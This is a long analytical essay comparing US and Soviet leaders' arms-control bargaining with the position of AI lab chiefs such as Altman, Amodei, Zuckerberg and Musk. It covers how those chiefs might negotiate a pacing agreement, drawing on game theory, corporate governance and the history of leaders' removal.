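# Heads of state and AI company founders as negotiating principals

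## Who is being compared, and what is a negotiating principal?

From the 1960s to the end of the Cold War, American presidents and Soviet general secretaries made a series of agreements limiting nuclear tests and nuclear weapons, although their governments distrusted each other throughout. In 2026, people in the AI industry began looking to that record for guidance. Several companies, usually known as frontier labs, compete to build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and by September the heads of some of them were saying that development had to slow. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reported that the proposals they floated depended on rivals acting together and, to some extent, on government regulation.

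The arms-control comparison appeared in the press that summer. In July, more than 1,200 employees of the labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown. Reporting on the statement in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) wrote that some experts, whom she did not name, favoured a deal akin to nuclear arms control, "with verification and mutual constraint". They had in mind a deal between countries, with China the obvious second party.

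AI labs face much the same problem as countries. Nolan's experts said no lab can credibly slow down alone, since it would lose ground to less cautious rivals. The labs therefore want someone to verify that a slowdown is happening and to hold every company to the same rules at once. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quoted Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, who likened the coming acceleration of AI to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and called for a coordinated slowdown. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed an international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear facilities, according to The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*.

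These nuclear parallels are looser than they seem, because an agency that inspects many countries under standing rules differs from a summit. The other plans that The Next Web described had no nuclear model. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency that could block a model's release, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted an industry-funded body under government oversight, like the one that supervises American stockbrokers. Under either plan, the heads of labs would answer to a regulator and would not need to bargain with their competitors. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* found Cold War thinking in an essay Amodei published in June, but the idea there was an alliance of democracies that uses supply chains and export controls against autocracies, which is closer to containment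 than to arms control.

The narrower comparison here supposes that a few people who run rival labs could meet, as Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev did, and agree to limits on one another. How far it holds depends partly on whether lab leaders are like heads of state.

### The terms of a bargain

A principal is the person in whose name a bargain is made and who can accept or refuse it. An agent works out the terms on the principal's behalf. In Moscow in July 1963, the veteran American diplomat Averell Harriman negotiated a partial ban on nuclear tests as the agent of John F. Kennedy, the principal, who could accept or refuse the text. The roles were similar at OpenAI in November 2026. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented a possible common measure of AI capability on 22 November, and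 that eight days later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed it to rival labs under their own names.

Discretion is the range of decisions a leader can make without anyone else's consent. Kennedy used his in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere so long as other states did not. Ratification is the consent that others must give before a leader's bargain takes effect. The test ban treaty needed it, and the Senate gave it in September by 80 votes to 19. Ratification can also be informal. If a company's best researchers would resign rather than work under a deal, the founder in effect needs their consent.

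A commitment is credible when the other side has reason to expect the promiser to keep it even if doing so becomes burdensome. A recent test is Anthropic's promise, made in September 2026, to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to the company. By the end of the year, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs had let evaluators in but had not given them the full access promised, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide. This is one critic's judgement, but if he is right, the promise was harder to keep than to make, and a rival would consider that when deciding how far to rely on the next one.

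Last, a personal relationship is what two leaders have learned about each other, and come to expect from each other, through direct dealings, whether friendly or hostile. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev met only once as leaders, at Vienna in 1961, and the meeting went badly. They also exchanged letters for two years, including during the Cuban missile crisis, and by 1963 each had a fair idea of how the other behaved under pressure.

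### The two casts

The comparison covers three pairs of Cold War leaders. Kennedy and Khrushchev concluded the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Their foreign ministers signed it, along with Britain's. Nixon and Brezhnev signed the two SALT I agreements in Moscow in May 1972: a treaty restricting defences against ballistic missiles and a five-year interim agreement capping launchers for long-range missiles. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in Washington in December 1987, which abolished both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

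The other group is the lab chiefs, the people who speak for leading AI companies in dealings with their rivals, whether or not they founded those companies. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* confirms that Altman and Amodei were still chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic at the start of December 2026. Each co-founded his company. Amodei now has public shareholders, since Anthropic went public in mid-November in what The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* described as the biggest initial offering in history. Elon Musk speaks for SpaceXAI, which grew out of xAI, the company he founded in 2023. Mark Zuckerberg heads Meta, which he co-founded as Facebook.

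Google is a difficult case. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010, Google bought it in 2014, and he was the obvious person for a rival to call until he stepped down as its chief executive on 5 August 2026. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) places the change in the context of model delays and a string of departures. He became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and handed over day-to-day operations, according to AFP's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026). Google's *Featured authors* page lists him under both new titles and Sundar Pichai as chief executive of both Google and Alphabet.

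Koray Kavukcuoglu now heads the lab. In late November he told the Financial Times that he still worked very closely with Hassabis, but acknowledged that Hassabis's priorities had moved away from research on frontier language models. The interview ran in Arabic under Stephen Morris's byline as *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*.

By the definition above, Google's principal is Pichai, a hired executive who founded neither company. Hassabis belongs in the comparison because he is a founder whom other founders know and listen to (Altman and Musk both spoke well of his regulatory plan), but since August he has looked more like an influential adviser than someone who could accept or refuse a bargain.

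Chinese labs have leaders as well. AFP counts DeepSeek, founded by Liang Wenfeng, and Moonshot, co-founded by Yang Zhilin, among Google's competitors. An agreement among the Americans would not bind either of them.

### What a pacing agreement would limit

A pacing agreement is an agreement among frontier labs to limit how fast they make their models more capable, without necessarily stopping development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that set off much of the discussion, Amodei (2026) wrote that pacing means companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models and third-party evaluators confirm it. His plan had three steps: evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. Only the second step would have the American lab chiefs bargaining with one another,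 and he thought even some of that coordination would need government support.

SALT I limited the number of missile launchers, each of them a silo or a submarine tube, and American satellites could count Soviet silos without permission. A pacing agreement would limit the rate of improvement in AI, which sits on computers and has no agreed unit of measurement. Two rather different ideas for doing this came out within hours of each other on 30 November 2026.

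Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for legislation that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. His proposal included a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could work on more advanced ones, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Anthropic meanwhile adopted an experimental 14-day wait of its own and delayed pretraining its next model (the long first stage of building it) by at least six weeks. These delays are short by the standards of arms treaties, but Amodei argued that six weeks is a lot when American frontier labs "are rarely more than a few months apart", as quoted in The Business Times.

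The other idea uses a measure of capability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed evolving limits on how smart AI may become relative to people, with a series of thresholds that a lab could pass only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. To locate the thresholds they suggested perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th word (or fragment of a word) in a passage of N of them, then

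perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ ).

Lower scores are better, and a score of 8 means that the model's predictions of the next word were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words.

The proposal has obvious problems as a basis for a treaty. The perplexity score depends on which text a lab uses and how its software splits that text into pieces. According to Diario TI, Pachocki conceded that perplexity is hard to compare across labs and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's figures, because the figures come from the company's internal code. The proposal does not specify where the first limit would be, who would verify compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. A waiting period is at least the same length in every lab, but someone would still have to be on site to confirm that the new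 model is not in use. Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for verification for roughly this reason.

Most of what the labs have done so far falls short of arms control. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), which assessed the AI dialogue that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September, classifies measures that restrain neither side and have no verification or enforcement as confidence-building measures. These reduce opacity between rivals and lower the risk of accidents. OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity scores is a measure of this kind. Anthropic's 14-day wait does impose a restraint, but only on Anthropic.

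OpenAI and Amodei also disagree about who the parties would be. OpenAI's standards would depend on agreement among labs, which makes the lab chiefs full principals. Amodei would put his limits into law, so Congress would decide, and the chiefs' opinions of each other would matter much less.

### When a relationship can change the outcome

Two leaders' relationship changes an outcome if the result would have been different with a stranger in one leader's place who had the same powers and faced the same interests. This standard is hard to meet, and elementary game theory helps show when a relationship could meet it.

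Suppose two labs each choose to slow down or to race. Write R for what a lab gets if both slow, P if both race, T if it races while the other slows, and S if it slows while the other races. In a prisoner's dilemma T > R > P > S. Racing pays better whatever the rival does, so in a single round even complete confidence in the rival gives a lab no reason to slow. But suppose a lab would honestly prefer a joint slowdown to winning, so that R > T. Game theorists call this an assurance game. The lab should now slow down if the probability it assigns to the rival's slowing is greater than

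(P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)].

With R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, the threshold is two-thirds. A chief who sees a 50 per cent chance that his counterpart will slow will race, and one who knows his counterpart well enough to put the chance at 80 per cent will slow. Personal acquaintance can therefore change a chief's decision by changing his estimate.

OpenAI's founders wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control to it, and complained of making safety decisions without knowing whether other labs kept comparable standards. Taken at face value, that describes an assurance game. Kavukcuoglu's remark that "being at the frontier is priority zero", quoted in Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, sounds more like the prisoner's dilemma. Even in that game, cooperation is possible if the players expect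 to meet again. If each stops cooperating for good once the other cheats, neither gains by cheating so long as the chance of another round is at least (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff from cheating while the other cooperates, R the payoff when both cooperate, and P the payoff when both cheat.

Five conditions follow from this reasoning and from the definitions above. They are a test made for this comparison, and nobody in the debate has proposed them as a set. Later sections apply the test to both groups. Each condition is a matter of degree. A lab chief who fails one might still reach a deal, but probably not because of his relationship with the other negotiator.

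1. Both leaders have discretion. If a leader trusts his counterpart but cannot act on that trust without permission, the opinion that counts belongs to whoever gives the permission.

2. Both expect to stay. The chance of another round is partly the chance that the same two people will be there to play it. A successor inherits the text of an agreement without the acquaintance behind it.

3. They may lawfully talk. No American or Soviet law stopped a president and a general secretary from discussing limits on what they built. Companies face antitrust law, which forbids competitors to restrain competition by agreement, and Amodei's own essay concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging".

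4. Few others must agree. Two leaders have one relationship to look after. Five have ten, and seven have twenty-one, so a single bad one becomes more likely and a single good one settles less.

5. No institution already does the work of trust. Under the 1987 treaty American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile bases, and neither leader had to rely on his impression of the other to know whether the missiles were gone. Evaluators with full access to every lab would do the same for a waiting period. The better they did it, the less it would matter whether Altman believed Amodei.

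## What can each leader commit to alone?

Trust between two leaders only matters for deals that each of them can deliver. Political scientists usually describe that limit in terms from Putnam's (1988) *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, which pictures a national leader playing at two tables at once. The leader's foreign counterparts sit at the first table, and legislators, government agencies, interest groups and the leader's own political advisers sit at the second. A leader who makes a concession that is sensible at the first table may lose his seat at the second.

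Putnam defined a leader's win-set as the range of deals that the people at home would approve if they could only vote yes or no. The approval can be informal. Two leaders can agree only where their win-sets overlap.

Suppose two labs are bargaining over how many days a new model must wait before it may help to build its successor. The people behind the first lab's chief will accept at most 60 days, and those behind the second's want at least 30, so both sides would approve any figure from 30 to 60. If the first chief's board cuts its limit to 40 days, the range shrinks to between 30 and 40, which favours his side. If the board cuts it to 20, no deal is possible. A tighter limit therefore helps a negotiator until it rules out a deal. During the Panama Canal negotiations, Jimmy Carter's secretary of state openly used such a constraint when he reminded the Panamanians that at least 67 senators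 would have to accept the treaty.

A leader with few constraints can agree to more, which makes a deal more likely, but he cannot plausibly refuse a demand by claiming that he lacks the power to accept it.

Putnam also distinguished voluntary defection, in which a leader breaks a promise he could keep, from involuntary defection, in which he wants to keep his promise but the people at home refuse. Personal acquaintance helps mostly with voluntary defection, since a leader may judge his counterpart's character correctly and still misjudge the counterpart's legislature or board. Putnam found that the negotiators at the 1978 Bonn economic summit, who were allies and met often, were usually wrong about one another's domestic politics.

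### SALT I and SALT II

Nixon signed two agreements in Moscow in May 1972, and each needed a different kind of consent. The State Department (1972) recommended that he send the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty to the Senate, where a treaty needs two-thirds of the votes. It recommended that he send the five-year Interim Agreement on missile launchers to both houses for approval by joint resolution. The Interim Agreement could not take effect unless the treaty did. This procedure followed from a 1961 law that barred the president from limiting American forces except by treaty or with the approval of Congress.

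Before the ratification votes, the two governments had an understanding that neither would do anything the agreements prohibited unless one of them gave notice that it would not ratify. This constrained the United States in practice, because the treaty ruled out finishing a missile-defence site already under construction in Montana. Nixon could keep to the understanding for a few months on his own authority, but he could not make it a lasting obligation.

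To win votes, Nixon spoke to members of five congressional committees in June and told them he was not asking them to take his decision "on blind faith", according to the Nixon Foundation's *RN Briefs Congressional Officials on Arms Reduction* (2011). The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved both agreements unanimously in July, and the full Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to two on 3 August, according to the U.S. Army's *SMDC History*.

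The Interim Agreement met more opposition because it allowed the Soviet Union more launchers than the United States. The administration argued that American bombers, overseas bases and multiple warheads made up the difference. Senator Henry Jackson countered that in a future permanent treaty "technology cannot substitute for numbers", according to a press report reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972). He dropped a harsher proposal, which threatened to end the agreement over a Soviet build-up, and the administration accepted his demand that any later treaty give the two sides equal numbers. Congress approved the agreement with that demand attached. Nixon (1972), in *Remarks on Signing a Joint Resolution Approving the Interim Agreement*, called the process a "cooperative venture". The agreement took effect on 3 October.

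Jackson narrowed the American win-set for SALT II, though he did not stop SALT I. At Vladivostok in November 1974, Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed to an equal ceiling of 2,400 missiles and bombers for each country.

Carter and Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty in Vienna on 18 June 1979, and Carter sent it to the Senate four days later. Its prospects were already weakening when Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December, according to the Byrd Center's *Senator Byrd and the SALT II Treaty*. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to delay the debate. The White House (1980) said he still thought the treaty served American security but considered the moment inappropriate. The Senate never ratified the treaty. This is close to what Putnam calls involuntary defection, in which a leader cannot get a deal ratified at home, though unusually the other party's behaviour had narrowed the range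 of deals the Senate would ratify.

Both countries nevertheless said they would keep to SALT II's limits. Ronald Reagan had criticised the SALT process during his 1980 campaign, but he went along with the limits until May 1986. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks II (SALT II)* recounts that he then said he would base future decisions on the Soviet threat and not on "a flawed SALT II Treaty". So an unratified bargain lasted for years as presidential policy, and one president's announcement was enough to end it.

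### What a general secretary needed

The Presidium of the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet Union's nominal parliament, ratified treaties as a formality. The consent that mattered came from the Politburo, the committee of senior party figures that ruled the country, and from the military and the defence industry. Putnam wrote that ratification need not be democratic, citing the special role of Japan's military in ratifying the London Naval Treaty of 1930.

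Brezhnev needed his colleagues' approval for much of what he negotiated. From 1969 a Politburo commission under Dmitri Ustinov, who oversaw the defence industry, supervised the Soviet side of SALT. It included the defence ministry, the foreign ministry, the KGB and the weapons-makers, so objections usually surfaced before a proposal reached the Americans. In May 1972, two weeks before the Moscow summit, Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, and some of Brezhnev's colleagues wanted to call off the meeting. Brezhnev had to win the argument in the Politburo before he could receive Nixon. At Vladivostok he argued by telephone with his defence minister, Andrei Grechko, who disliked Brezhnev's concessions.

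Gorbachev had more freedom to act alone, or assumed more. In February 1987 he got the Politburo to agree to negotiate on intermediate-range missiles separately from Reagan's missile-defence programme. That April he offered the Americans the elimination of the SS-23, whose range Soviet commanders put at 400 kilometres, below the treaty's 500-kilometre threshold. Senior officers resented the concession for years, but they did not block the treaty.

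Soviet constraints were real but less visible than Washington's. Anyone could count senators, and an American negotiator could cite them as a reason to refuse terms. Outsiders had to guess at the Soviet constraints, which made them less useful as a bargaining excuse and harder for the other side to plan around.

### Votes, boards and training runs

A company's shareholders vote on a few matters, such as board elections, charter changes and mergers, but not on whether to delay a training run. Under Delaware law, which governs most large American companies, the board manages the business, and in practice it leaves daily decisions to the executives. When Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model in November, American company law did not require it to ask shareholders.

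Founder control means voting rights that let founders decide shareholder votes whatever share of the company they own. It does not itself give anyone authority over a training run, but it determines who can punish an executive for slowing down or choose directors who would tell him not to. An executive protected by founder control can therefore commit to larger sacrifices.

Anthropic has the most elaborate arrangement. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, describes a single Class F share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Founder LLC holds the share, and its members are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five other co-founders. Each member has one vote, so any four can decide how to cast the share's votes (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If no majority forms, the share's votes are divided in the same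 proportions as the public's (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The share disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects and removes a majority of the company's directors, so the founders cannot choose most of the board even by voting together. When Anthropic filed, the trust had one vacant seat and four trustees: the health executive Neil Shah, the security analyst Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The trust does not run daily operations, and NDTV Profit noted that it cannot directly dismiss Amodei.

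It is harder to say how independent the trust would be in a real dispute. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders, together with employees who hold another special class of stock, to overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust resembles a good-governance body more than an AI safety body. If he is right, a founder majority with support from those employees could approve a pacing agreement over the trustees' objections, and perhaps cancel one the same way.

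Amodei therefore has less personal control than the 50.1 per cent figure suggests. He has one of seven votes inside Founder LLC and one seat on a board whose majority the trust selects. He also has executive authority, and probably the loyalty of a group that The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* described as close-knit and united since it left OpenAI in 2020. But that loyalty depends on the group's other members, so the head of a rival company would have to know them as well as Amodei to be sure of it.

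Under OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the directors of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business. (A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic is one too.) The foundation held a stake of about 26 per cent after the restructuring, and Microsoft about 27 per cent, so the foundation's control comes from its right to appoint directors. Its safety and security committee can also stop the release of a model. Altman sits on the foundation's board but does not control it by himself.

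Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk do not need the agreement of four of seven co-founders or an independent trust. Zuckerberg holds about 60 per cent of Meta's votes through shares with extra voting power, as Benzinga reported in August 2026, so he can elect its directors by himself. SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, also has two classes of shares, and its 2026 stock-market listing concentrated power in Musk, its chief executive.

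Google DeepMind has no separate shareholders to consult because Alphabet owns all of it. Kavukcuoglu can presumably reschedule a training run, but Alphabet decides the budget and the products that depend on the model. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have voting control through shares that carry ten votes each, which gave them a little over half of the votes in 2025, but Pichai runs the company.

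| Company | Likely signatory | Control of shareholder votes | Who chooses the board | Consent the signatory would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Founder LLC, 50.1%, cast as four of seven founders decide (Anthropic, October 2026) | Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority | The board and, in practice, most co-founders |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | No majority holder after the October 2025 restructuring | OpenAI Foundation | The company's board and, behind it, the foundation's |
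| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg, about 60% (Benzinga, August 2026) | Zuckerberg, through his votes | A board that he can replace |
| SpaceX (SpaceXAI) | Elon Musk | Concentrated in Musk through two share classes (2026) | Shareholders, with Musk dominant | A board on which he has great influence |
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Sundar Pichai | Page and Brin, a little over half together (2025) | Page and Brin, if they vote together | The board and, in practice, Page and Brin |

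### Who could sign a pacing agreement

Any of these chief executives could announce a delay to his own company's next model, much as Kennedy announced a halt to atmospheric tests. A binding agreement with rivals would probably go to the full board, because it could affect the company's value for years, and the company's lawyers would have to clear it under antitrust law. Shareholders generally wouldn't have to vote on it unless it changed the charter or formed part of a merger. So a lab chief has no equivalent of the 67 senators whose votes a president needed for a treaty, and on formal powers alone, most lab chiefs have more freedom to make commitments than an American president did.

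At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the people with special safety powers would also find it easier to defend a slowdown than to block one. OpenAI's committee can stop a release but cannot force one. Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' returns against the public benefit and the interests of people affected by its conduct, and the company warned investors that this could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities.

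Meta, SpaceX and Alphabet do not have that public-benefit duty. Their directors can still justify a slowdown as a way to avoid lawsuits, accidents or harsher regulation, and American courts generally give directors wide latitude over business decisions. A controlling founder cannot ignore the other shareholders' legal rights, but he can choose the directors who decide whether a slowdown is justified.

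A founder may also need the informal consent of staff and investors. Some of the pressure from staff at present favours restraint, since many lab employees signed the July statement. But that statement was about government action, so signing it is weaker evidence than being willing to see one's own project stopped. Investors can sell their shares, which matters to staff who are paid partly in shares. Google and Amazon own Anthropic stock with no general voting rights, so Google cannot use its holding to vote a rival into or out of a deal.

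Putnam's argument about bargaining strength applies here too. If Amodei tells a rival that his board will accept a 30-day wait but not a 90-day one, the rival can see in the prospectus that most of the board answers to someone other than Amodei. Zuckerberg would have trouble making the same claim. Because he could deliver a larger concession than Amodei could, his counterparts would press him for one.

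### When the promise can be withdrawn

A leader with wide discretion can easily enter or leave a bargain. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the closest thing to a test of this. The policy, first published in September 2023, is a set of rules that ties the company's safeguards to the capabilities of its models. Anthropic originally pledged to pause development if its safeguards could not keep up. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, and the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

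Amodei could not change the policy alone. Under the rules before the rewrite, the chief executive and a designated safety officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the trust. But they were all part of Anthropic's own governance. No competitor had a right to object or be notified, and none had given up anything in return for the pledge.

Leaving a ratified treaty is harder in some ways, but a US president has done it without asking the Senate. The ABM Treaty needed the approval of 67 senators to take effect. It let either country withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, and the country leaving had to explain what those events were. George W. Bush gave that notice in December 2001, and the treaty ended the following June.

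Ratification gave the Soviet Union, and later Russia, a text that defined what counted as withdrawal, a public explanation and six months to respond, but it did not make the ABM Treaty permanent. The Senate votes of 88 members in favour may also have made it harder for the presidents after Nixon to withdraw, though both sides' continuing interest in the treaty probably did more to keep it in force for thirty years. The unratified SALT II had none of these protections after 1980, and Reagan abandoned it without a notice period.

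A pacing agreement could also include a notice clause, but the length of the notice period is hard to set. If the leading labs are as close together as Amodei believes, a lab that feared it was falling behind would be reluctant to wait six months before speeding up. A two-week notice period would be easier to accept but would give a rival little time to react.

Anthropic's defenders reasonably object to the comparison with treaties, because a company that changes its own policy has not broken an agreement with anyone. The original pledge would have required Anthropic to stop while others continued, which is the worst outcome for a lab in either of the games described earlier. A lab can refuse to stop alone and still want a joint slowdown, and even keep to one. Anthropic took much the same position in the prospectus. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators on its own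 but will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too.

I think this reply succeeds against the charge of bad faith.

It does less to reassure a rival about the future. The February rewrite shows that Anthropic's leaders found a burdensome promise no longer worth keeping when competitors might be level or ahead. Signing an agreement would not end that fear, because each lab would still be unable to see everything the others were doing, and a rumour of a secret training run could revive it. Amodei's good character would not be enough to reassure a rival, because a sincere leader who believed the rumour would have the same reason to leave the agreement as a cynical one.

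## Who can remove them, and how long do they last?

An arms agreement can outlast the leaders who made it. The Limited Test Ban Treaty took effect in October 1963. Kennedy was assassinated six weeks later, and Khrushchev's colleagues forced him out the following October, but both governments kept observing the treaty. However, whatever the two men had learned about each other was no longer useful. A lab chief who plans to rely on a rival's character therefore has to consider how long the rival will be in charge and who could remove him.

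### Khrushchev, Nixon and Altman

The Soviet Communist Party's rules gave the power to choose and dismiss its leader to the Central Committee, a body of a few hundred officials that met a few times a year. Between meetings the Politburo, then called the Presidium, ran the country. In June 1957 most of the Politburo voted to remove Khrushchev. He replied that only the Central Committee could do that. His defence minister, Georgy Zhukov, had the committee's members flown to Moscow on military aircraft, and they kept Khrushchev in office.

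The men who moved against Khrushchev in 1964, including Brezhnev, prepared better. They sounded out Central Committee members for months and won over the head of the KGB. On 12 October Brezhnev telephoned Khrushchev at his holiday house on the Black Sea and called him back to Moscow. The Politburo attacked his record for two days, and he agreed to go. On 14 October the Central Committee approved his retirement. The Politburo prevailed because, before acting, it had secured the support of the committee, which held the formal power.

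Congress had the formal power to remove Nixon. The House of Representatives can impeach a president by a simple majority, and the Senate can then remove him by a two-thirds vote. In late July 1974 the Supreme Court ordered Nixon to hand over recordings of his conversations, and a House committee approved three articles of impeachment. On 5 August he released a recording in which he had agreed to use the CIA to obstruct the FBI's investigation of the Watergate break-in. Two days later senior Republicans told him that he had perhaps half of the 34 senators he needed to survive a trial. The prospect of removal led him to resign on 9 August, before the full House had voted on impeachment.

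Richard Nixon signed a nuclear testing treaty with Brezhnev in Moscow five weeks before he resigned in August 1974. Gerald Ford met Brezhnev at Vladivostok that November. Henry Kissinger was still secretary of state, so the Soviets were still dealing with a negotiator they knew.

At OpenAI, the non-profit's board had the undisputed right to dismiss Sam Altman. It did not need investors' consent, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on it. On 17 November 2023, Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, told Altman on a video call that he had lost his job. 凤凰网's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026) recounts the call, drawing on the journalist Karen Hao's book about the company. The board accused Altman of not being consistently candid with it.

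Within three days of Altman's dismissal, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, signed their letter first, although she had taken complaints about Altman's management to the board. Sutskever signed too. Four days after the dismissal the board agreed to take Altman back, and 凤凰网 notes that most of the directors who had decided to dismiss him later left. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*, messages that emerged in court in 2026 show Altman, Murati and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in contact while the new board was being formed, so Altman was involved in discussing who would supervise him.

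Altman's removal from OpenAI looks more like the failed attempt to oust Khrushchev in 1957 than his fall in 1964. In both the 1957 attempt and the OpenAI case, a small group voted to remove a leader without first securing the support of the larger group on which everyone depended. Unlike the Central Committee, which could legally overrule the Politburo, OpenAI's employees could not overrule the board and could only leave. But their departure would have left the board with little to govern. A rival who relied on OpenAI's governing documents that week would have wrongly concluded that Altman would not return.

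### What a lab chief answers for

Company directors owe duties of care and loyalty, and shareholders who think the directors have breached them can sue on the company's behalf. Such suits rarely lead to a chief executive's removal, because courts give directors latitude. Shareholders in a public benefit corporation can also sue on the grounds that the directors struck the wrong balance between profit and purpose. Delaware allows this only if they hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Any large fund that owned Anthropic shares would meet that threshold.

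Elon Musk, a lab chief himself, made the most serious attempt to remove another through the courts. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman, accusing them of turning a charity into a business. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years. He wanted $150 billion in damages, the reversal of the 2025 restructuring and Altman's removal, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

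The trial opened in Oakland on 28 April 2026. On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed his claims. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. He therefore had to show harm after August 2021 on one count, November 2021 on another and August 2022 on a third (International Business Times, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, 2026), but the jury thought any harm had come earlier.

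So Altman kept his job on a point of timing, and the court never decided whether he had betrayed the charity. Musk said he would appeal. His company also sued OpenAI separately, accusing it of stealing trade secrets. South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge dismissed that suit in June. The dismissal is under appeal. Neither case has weakened Altman's position. Still, Musk could at least ask an American judge to remove Altman, which no general secretary could do with the president he was negotiating with.

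Capital is a more regular constraint, because investors who cannot dismiss a chief can still decline to fund him. Mowshowitz, reading Anthropic's prospectus, calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it, and that its operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. It had also promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, about six times what it held. OpenAI aims to spend around $600 billion on computing by 2030, according to India TV News' *OpenAI Compute Chief Sachin Katti to exit on November 15* (2026). Sums like these have to come from customers or new investors.

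Staff can also leave one at a time, with less upheaval than in 2023. India TV News lists Fidji Simo, Brad Lightcap, Denise Dresser and several other senior people who left OpenAI or moved to advisory roles in 2026, as well as a safety lead, David Robinson, who resigned. These exits have not removed Altman, but they have changed who runs the company. *OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman, pre-IPO* (Parekh, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Verge, describes Altman as chief executive and Brockman as in charge of daily operations, with a wider remit after each departure. A rival trying to judge whether OpenAI would keep a promise about training runs might benefit from knowing Brockman too.

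### Is their power borrowed?

Some commentators distinguish leaders who own their power, and keep it however they perform, from those who borrow it and keep it only while their backers are satisfied. On this view, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis depend on the support of investors, employees or a parent company, and would lose it if their AI stopped improving. Musk owns more of his power, though he too needs capital. If this is right, a pacing agreement would require most lab chiefs to give up the progress that keeps them in office.

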